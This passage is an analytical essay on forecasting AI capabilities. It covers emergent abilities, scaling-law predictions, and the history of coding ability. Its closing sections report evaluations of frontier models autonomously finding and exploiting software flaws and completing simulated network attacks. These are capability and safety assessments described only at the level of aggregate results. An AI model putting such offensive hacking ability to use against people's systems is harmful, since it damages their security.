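- The outputs are just as open-ended, so even for a known input it is hard to say in advance what the model will produce.

Arithmetic is a simple example of an abrupt change. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. Versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

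Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather. The average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day, because individual days vary far more than the average does. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance hardly changes.

The third claim does not depend on sudden jumps, because a model may have had an ability for months before anyone tries it. Ganguli and colleagues experimented with using language models to recommend products, a job for which companies normally build specialised systems. Larger models did this better, with very little effort from the researchers and hardly any training data for the task. A model can also keep its broader abilities when it is built into a narrow product. Players of a fantasy game built on GPT-3 found that they could get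 it to discuss any topic.

The predictable part of scaling gives companies an excellent reason to spend money on it. Ganguli and colleagues describe how scaling laws turned the development of large models from trial and error into something more like engineering, because developers can calculate the resources they need for a given result. But that result is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. A company can therefore commit to an expensive training run with good reason to expect a better model, and still not know what the model will be better at.

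### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of abilities, such as three-digit addition, that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls these abilities emergent and concludes that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In a typical case, models do no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes and then improve steeply.

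One case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM without that change, and PaLM beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had tested for this skill and still misjudged what the model needed to acquire it.

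Some techniques also start to work only in models above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, was no better than asking for the answer directly in models trained with fewer than about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggested that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with many layers, and that questions about facts may need enough parameters to store the facts. But they admitted that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps.

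Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving smoothly, and that researchers had created the apparent jumps in ability by using all-or-nothing scores. For example, if a problem takes ten independent steps and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

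| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who gives partial credit sees steady progress from the first row to the last. One who counts only perfect answers sees nothing, then a little, then a leap. The first row also shows how a small model can look wholly incapable when it isn't. It would solve about one problem in a thousand, so on a test with 100 problems it would most likely score zero. (In reality the steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, but their approximation produces curves much like the published ones.)

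They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many digits a model got wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps seldom appeared under the other rules. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

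Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but they replied that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. Schaeffer and colleagues have an answer to the second point, because multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 40% gets no credit if it still gives another option 45%. On the tasks they checked with Google's LaMDA models, the jumps vanished when they scored each model's probabilities instead of its choices.

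Other researchers found jumps that did not vanish when they changed the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved copies of models at many points during training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. They scored the copies by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Someone who knew the threshold could use the scaling law to estimate when a larger model would cross it, but researchers can find the threshold only by testing models that have already crossed it.

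*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous scores and in the network's internal activity during a single training run. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem right about much of the original evidence, including the famous arithmetic example, but wrong if they mean that every jump is an illusion.

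### What survives the reply

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, drew a much bigger conclusion in its article about the paper, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That conclusion would not follow even if every jump were due to scoring.

All-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about. A bridge calculation with one wrong step out of ten is wrong. To predict when a model will be able to do a whole job, a forecaster must convert the smooth curve of accuracy per step into the steep curve of fully correct results, which magnifies any error. For a job with 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives 37% fully correct results, and 99.9% gives 90%. A forecaster could therefore predict accuracy per step to within one percentage point, which would normally be excellent, and still be badly wrong about whether the model is useful.

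A jump can also come from a new way of using a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. A chart of how well models add without such prompting might be smooth and still not help anyone predict the improvement.

The most serious difficulty is that somebody must think of a skill before anyone can test for it. Schaeffer and colleagues could draw a smooth curve for addition because other researchers had already noticed that GPT-3 could add. A gentler score still needs test questions and correct answers, and nobody writes these for a skill that hasn't occurred to them. Wei and colleagues remarked that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform from a few examples, and changing the score doesn't reveal more of that range. This limits recall in particular,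 because a company can't declare an ability it never thought to look for.

### Forecasting a named ability

Researchers have made progress in forecasting skills they identify in advance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a coding test from the results of much smaller models, and newer methods cover a wider range of tests.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted test scores directly from computing power. Their formula is

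−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing), C is the computing power, and A and α are numbers that the researchers fit separately for each test. Suppose that on some test, ten times the computing power halves −ln(Q). Each tenfold increase then replaces the score with its square root, so a series of ever larger models might score 0.8%, 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. On a chart this looks like a sudden awakening followed by a plateau, although the models follow one simple formula throughout.

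The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Their predictions were off by an average of only two percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that training computing power grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate the forecast covers only roughly 14 months.

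Krajewski and colleagues also left out any model that scored less than five points above chance when they fitted the formula, because such low scores were too noisy. In the invented series above, they would have had to ignore the 0.8% and would have needed at least two more scores to determine both A and α. By then the ability would have reached 30%. The method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow, but it is hard to use for predicting that one is about to appear.

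*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is less encouraging. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could completely change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were erratic in one study but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better.

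Both results can be true. The Apple team trained all its models by the same recipe and tested them on popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues used models with different training data and counted a task as predictable only if performance on it followed a simple curve. A company forecasting its own next model is more like the Apple team, since it controls the recipe and can train as many small versions as it can afford. Outsiders have to estimate a trend from models that differ in ways they often can't see. This is some reason to expect a company's private forecasts to be better than public ones, at least for tests it has thought to run.

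The company loses part of that advantage whenever it changes how it trains its models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reviews experiments with small stand-ins for large models. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from stand-ins that used a thousandth of the computing power. In another, small models no longer reliably identified the best training data once other settings changed. A developer can find out whether predictions from small models hold for a large one only by training large models, which is the expense the small ones were meant to avoid.

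Using more information than the average loss can improve the forecasts. Models with the same loss usually perform about equally well, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that they can differ substantially. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecast from the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens and its test scores so far. Using data from the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points. The usual S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers had given it the true future loss.

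The difference was greatest for model families that had not been used to fit the curves. On these, the usual method's error was around four times as high as on familiar families. Hu and colleagues' own method did better, and it also worked on tasks absent from its training. But it still needed the model's early scores on each task, so someone had to have already chosen the task and started measuring. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

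Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, came closer to predicting an ability before it exists. Howe trained 30 tiny language models with the same settings but different random starting points, and waited for each to learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the same text. To do this, a model first needs a component that looks back at the previous token. The ability appeared about 975 training steps (roughly 15% of the run) after that component formed. Howe used half of the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within the window in all 15 of the others. A warning based on the loss came only about 50 steps before the ability, when the change was already under way.

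Howe then looked for cases where the method fails. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token is useful for a different reason, the component formed even in models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring a second signal removed the false alarms, but finding that signal took a detailed understanding of how the models copy text. Howe claims success only for named abilities with a known precursor, in small models. Building a similar alarm for persuasion would require discovering what forms inside a model before it becomes persuasive.

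### A forecast that came due

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a forecast for frontier models, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which has since been tested against actual results. Companies no longer disclose how much computing power most of these models use, so the researchers used release dates to extrapolate the rating that models earn when people compare their answers side by side. They then converted the rating into benchmark scores. On past data from 38 models, the typical error was about 9.5 points.

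The researchers made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, for example with better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. For January 2026, they expected 54% on this benchmark with weak elicitation and 87% with strong. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking contests, they expected 55% and 66%.

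Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with the best score yet on SWE-bench Verified, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic based the model's Cybench score on 39 of the 40 tasks.

| Benchmark | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues (strong elicitation) | Median forecast in the AI Digest survey | Claude Opus 4.5 |
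|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The statistical extrapolation and the survey respondents both slightly overestimated coding ability and greatly underestimated hacking ability. Some respondents underestimated hacking because they guessed at companies' motives, but the extrapolation, which ignored motives, was only four points closer to the actual result.

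Pimpale and colleagues noticed that strong elicitation made much less difference on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, probably because people had put far less effort into elicitation for Cybench. They warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer, but on coding it was too optimistic. Effort is hard to extrapolate because it depends on what companies and testers decide to work on, so knowing their intentions might have helped.

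The error on hacking would also have been easy to miss shortly before the deadline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 60% on Cybench, which would have made the forecast look slightly too high. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so nobody could have used this method in 2023 to forecast either score.

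## Coding: from a surprise to the main product

Years before SWE-bench and Cybench existed, OpenAI discovered that one of its language models could write simple programs, which the company had not planned. It decided to train a model for coding only after this discovery. By 2023, it could forecast part of the next model's coding performance before training had finished.

### 2020: GPT-3 turns out to write code

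*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. Earlier language models typically needed thousands of examples and further training for each new task. The OpenAI team wanted one model that could pick up a language task from an instruction or a handful of examples. They tested GPT-3 on translation, question answering, unscrambling words, arithmetic and many other tasks, but not on programming.

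GPT-3 could still write short programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall that in early experiments at OpenAI, it produced simple Python programs from docstrings, the plain-language notes in which programmers explain what a piece of code does. The team found this rudimentary but exciting, because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". Outside OpenAI, the web developer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to lay out web pages from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* quotes the programmer John Carmack, who felt a slight shiver at this "almost accidental" discovery.

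GPT-3's ability to write programs has an ordinary explanation in its training data. The mix was 60% filtered web crawl, 22% web pages collected by following links, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. OpenAI added no collection of code, but the web is full of programming tutorials, manuals and forum answers. On such pages a program often follows an English description of what it does, so training rewarded GPT-3 for turning descriptions into programs. Brown and colleagues didn't report how much code passed their filter, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much GPT-3 was trained on.

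So the ability was surprising because nobody had planned it, not because it defied explanation. In *Language & Coding Creativity*, written while she worked at OpenAI, Murati (2022) notes that GPT-3 can generate code although it was "built to do just one thing": predict the next word.

Some people had even expected coding ability. Brown and colleagues put "code and writing auto-completion" first in their list of beneficial uses for language models, though they didn't test it. In the blog post *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), the developer mentions having used TabNine for about a year. That tool completes whole lines of code and was built on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. A careful outsider could have listed coding as a likely ability in 2019, but would probably have pictured a better autocomplete, whereas GPT-3 could write a small program from a description alone.

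### 2021: OpenAI trains for it

OpenAI built Codex to find out how good a language model could get at code if it was trained for that purpose. Chen and colleagues started with models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

OpenAI collected that code in May 2020, the month Brown and colleagues published their paper, and described Codex in July 2021. The company therefore seems to have acted on its discovery before most outsiders had heard of it, although the date doesn't prove why it first wanted the code. Anyone tracking OpenAI's intent through its announcements would have been up to 14 months behind.

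The team also needed a way to tell whether Codex worked. Researchers had often scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That is a poor measure, because a program can differ from the reference by one character and fail, or look nothing like it and work. Chen and colleagues found that their models' wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than the correct ones did.

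Their alternative was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems, some comparable to simple questions in programmers' job interviews. Each problem gives the model a docstring and the name and inputs of a function (a self-contained piece of a program). The researchers then run the model's code against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, and the code must pass all of them to count as correct. A unit test for a function that returns the larger of two numbers might give it 3 and 7 and check that it returns 7. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems, and a model could have memorised them.

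| Model | Code in its training data | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, 12 billion parameters | Whatever was on the web pages | 0% | – |
| TabNine, largest free version | Specialised in code completion | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 8% of the mix, from GitHub | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 159 gigabytes of Python | 28.8% | 70.2% |
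| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | The same, plus correct standalone functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

(For Codex with 100 attempts, a more detailed table in the same paper gives 72.3%.)

GPT-J, built by researchers outside OpenAI, had half as many parameters as the GPT-3 model in the top row but was far better at these problems. Its developers had trained it on a general collection of text that happened to include a modest share of code. Codex-S had a narrower training target. The team trained it on extra examples from programming contests and open-source projects, selected to resemble HumanEval tasks, and its score rose by nine percentage points.

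Within the Codex family, scores rose steadily with model size, from 2% at 12 million parameters to 13% at 300 million, 21% at 2.5 billion and 29% at 12 billion.

### How GPT-3 could program and still score 0%

The 0% in the table comes from a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, rather than the full 175 billion, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the reports from 2020. The paper's summary labels the model only "GPT-3", but the chart behind it shows the smaller version. This difference in size can matter a great deal, as it did for three-digit addition.

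The tasks differed as well. A web page with a slightly misplaced button still makes an impressive demonstration, and people can choose which demonstrations to share. HumanEval gives no credit for a function that fails one test out of eight. So "GPT-3 can write simple programs" and "GPT-3 solves 0% of HumanEval" can both be true. But a cautious tester with only the smaller model and the strict benchmark would have reported that the model couldn't program, a year after people had watched the larger one do so.

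### Counting attempts

Codex's score more than doubles when it gets 100 attempts per problem, so any claim about its ability has to say how many it had. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a single problem, they generate n programs, count the number c that pass all the tests, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one.

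If a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 of them work, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those picks contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, while pass@1 is 2/10, or 20%. Treating 20% as the true success rate would give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. For HumanEval, they generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the estimates over all 164 problems.

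If an ability is what a model can do when used in some feasible way, the higher figure describes what Codex can do, but only for users who can recognise the working program among a hundred. The researchers could do this because they had the unit tests, but a programmer who asks for a new function usually has no complete set of tests for it. When the researchers instead picked the program to which Codex-S assigned the highest average probability, the share of problems solved fell from 77.5% to 44.5%.

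Codex also had trouble with longer instructions. Chen and colleagues tested it on chains of simple operations, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

That was good enough to sell. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. In August 2021, OpenAI (2021) invited businesses and developers to build their own products on Codex. The GPT-3 paper, published 15 months earlier, had included no programming test.

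### 2023: a forecast made before training ended

HumanEval also made it possible to predict coding performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

The researchers first set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They assumed that within each group the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute, the same kind of curve that the Apple team later fitted to whole benchmarks.

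OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems, which OpenAI shows in a chart, and almost as accurate for four of the other groups. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The 15 problems that OpenAI left out are a more serious limitation. Small models solved them too rarely for the researchers to extrapolate a trend, yet these are the problems on which a larger model might show new abilities.

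GPT-4 went on to solve 67.0% of the whole benchmark on the first attempt, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0%. OpenAI's forecasts were for groups of problems and covered only 149 of the 164, so they did not predict the 67.0% overall score. OpenAI also published the forecast together with the result and withheld GPT-4's size and computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

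HumanEval tests small Python functions, so even an accurate forecast of a model's score on it did not predict programming ability in general. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for interviews, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a contest site, put it in the bottom 5% of participants. Somebody who heard in 2023 that OpenAI could predict its model's coding ability might have thought the prediction covered a wider range of programming than it did.

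OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Even though the task was already defined and had a series of past scores, extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

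### Coding agents in late 2026

Coding has since moved to the centre of OpenAI's business. The description of an OpenAI podcast episode calls it the company's "deepest focus area" and traces it back to the "first sparks" with GPT-3. Codex is now the name of an agent that works on software for hours at a time, and *Inside OpenAI's Codex with Andrew Ambrosino* (Voorhees, 2026) mentions that OpenAI has merged it into a new version of ChatGPT. *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had to build a new system for storing its own code because demands on the old one had grown so fast. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison dates a clear improvement in coding agents to November 2025 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have now found a product that customers want.

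The tasks have become much larger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes that working engineers had requested in real software projects, chosen to be hard for current models. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, counting partial credit. The top score is almost the same as GPT-4's on HumanEval, where each problem requires only one short function. The models are still unreliable. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

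Agents do much worse without a clear request. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. In each of its 101 assignments, 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting information about what the software should do. The two best models, again Opus 5.5 and Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for whether their changes worked but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

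### Where the name came from

OpenAI could forecast coding ability in 2023 because it had a name for the ability, a test with automatic scoring, and a family of smaller models that could already code to some extent. These usually make an ability far more predictable, but the type of test also matters. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. HumanEval isn't multiple-choice, which may partly explain why OpenAI's method worked so well on it.

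A good test can also become unreliable. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it was dropping the benchmark because some tests were faulty and some of the material had leaked into training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

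Leaked solutions raise a score without any gain in ability, and tests that reject correct code lower it. Anyone who extrapolates the score is forecasting these faults as well as the models' abilities. These faults may partly explain why forecasters overestimated the 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

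OpenAI made coding a goal only after people tried GPT-3 on code and saw that it half worked. Chen and colleagues later found, to their surprise, that models that started from GPT-3 learned code faster than models that started from scratch but ended up no better at it. GPT-3's accidental skill therefore mattered mainly because it gave OpenAI a reason to try building Codex. The company could probably have built a similar model without it, if someone had thought the attempt worthwhile.

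This affects how strongly later successes in coding support the idea that intent predicts ability. If scoring starts in early 2020, coding lowers recall because it is a notable ability missing from the company's list, but if scoring starts in 2022, coding raises precision because it is a declared goal that the company met. We should expect companies to reach many of their goals when they choose them by looking at what their models can already partly do. That success rate shouldn't be applied to a promised ability that no existing model shows any sign of. A forecast for one ability also doesn't cover related ones. For example, OpenAI's curves for HumanEval included no estimate of how well a model that writes better code could break into other people's code.

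## Hacking and protein design: what general training brought with it

Training a model for one skill often improves other skills that use some of the same abilities, an effect researchers call transfer. For example, repairing a security flaw and exploiting one both require reading the code, working out what its programmer assumed, and finding an input that makes the assumption false. A defender then corrects the code, while an attacker uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner would not allow.

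Even checking a fix requires some of an attacker's knowledge. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone who uses AI to fix flaws to run two automatic checks on every fix. One tries to trigger the original flaw again, and the other confirms that the rest of the program still works. A model can pass the first check reliably only if it understands what triggers the flaw, which an attacker also wants to know. A company that rewarded its model only for good fixes could therefore still make it better at hacking.

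### What Anthropic found in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, but decided not to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, 12 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations got access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic explained in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its safety framework did not require this restriction.

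*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of tests at Anthropic. When asked, the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser, and wrote exploits for them (code or data that uses a flaw to attack a program). The oldest flaw the paper reports had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model for a serious flaw in the evening and have a complete exploit the next morning.

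The clearest comparison with an earlier model is a test on the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws it had found in the browser. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had evidently gained only some of an attacker's skills through transfer, since it could find the flaws but rarely exploit them. The test environment left out some of Firefox's protections, so these exploits wouldn't necessarily have worked against an ordinary copy of the browser. Mythos Preview did get past such protections in a separate case.

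A ninetyfold increase in exploits can come from a much smaller improvement in underlying skills. Suppose each model made 300 attempts, which would put the success rates at 0.7% and 60%. If an exploit takes ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, as in the earlier example of all-or-nothing scoring, each step would have succeeded about 61% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 95% for Mythos Preview. Real exploits don't divide so neatly, but general progress in writing and checking code could produce a large jump in successful exploits in this way.

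Anthropic also regularly tests its models on a much wider range of software, about a thousand open-source projects. The models get one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from one to five.

| Severity of the crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (the mildest) | About 250–275 | 595 |
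| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Level 5 (complete control of the program) | 0 | 10 |

Mild crashes slightly more than doubled, while the most serious result rose from zero occurrences to ten. Mythos Preview still caused no crash at over 90% of the entry points, though many of those may have had no flaw to find.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have" its hacking capabilities. They attribute these to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting software flaws.

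Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its findings, which will let anyone confirm later that it had them in April. It also paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

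### Tests by the UK government, and OpenAI's Astra

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). No model could complete these exercises before April 2025.

AISI also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, so the improvement looks more moderate when partial progress is counted. The model was still gaining from extra computing power when it reached AISI's spending limit, which suggests that an attacker with a larger budget would get further. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the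 model could set off alarms without consequences, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the network attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck on that simulation, and no model had completed it before. A record that listed abilities by model name would not have shown this improvement, because the name hadn't changed.

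AISI measures a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon at 80% success doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt.

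AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of general software tasks AI models can complete doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. If hacking ability comes largely from programming ability, the two should improve at about the same pace, and they did. This is weak evidence for transfer, since companies may have trained for both.

OpenAI soon had a model that raised the same worries. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company confirmed its suspicion from August that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

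Models may have read about those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer of the test's limits. During this test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The version of Astra that OpenAI first released refuses requests to write exploits.

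OpenAI listed cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra leads and described plans to give defenders wider access. It did not present Astra's hacking ability as an accident. But after Mythos Preview, any company training a frontier model had reason to expect it to be good at hacking, so Astra's results are weak evidence of whether companies originally planned for the ability.

### In what sense nobody planned it

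The claim that nobody trained Mythos Preview to hack relies on Anthropic's own account. The company's system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public web contains plenty of writing about security flaws, but that doesn't make hacking a training target unless Anthropic added it for that purpose. The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out exercises close to hacking, such as finding and fixing bugs.

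Anthropic had announced part of the ability, finding flaws, as a goal before Mythos Preview came out. By March 2026 it was offering some customers an early version of Claude Code Security, a product that finds and patches flaws. Therefore, only the ability to exploit flaws can count as unplanned.

Some people did expect the ability, and AISI was already tracking it. Ben Asher and colleagues write that Anthropic noticed in late 2025 that Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws. The team built a harder test from old Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 did surprisingly well on it. Some of those flaws might have been in the training data, so the researchers asked the model to search the current version of Firefox for new ones.

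In two weeks the model found 22 flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. When Ben Asher and colleagues published these results on March 6, they wrote that models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

The warning came true within a month, but its authors may have been describing something they had already begun to see. Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, ten days before the warning appeared, and all five authors also worked on the April report. The warning gave the public a month's notice, but it can't show that Anthropic expected the ability before the model existed.

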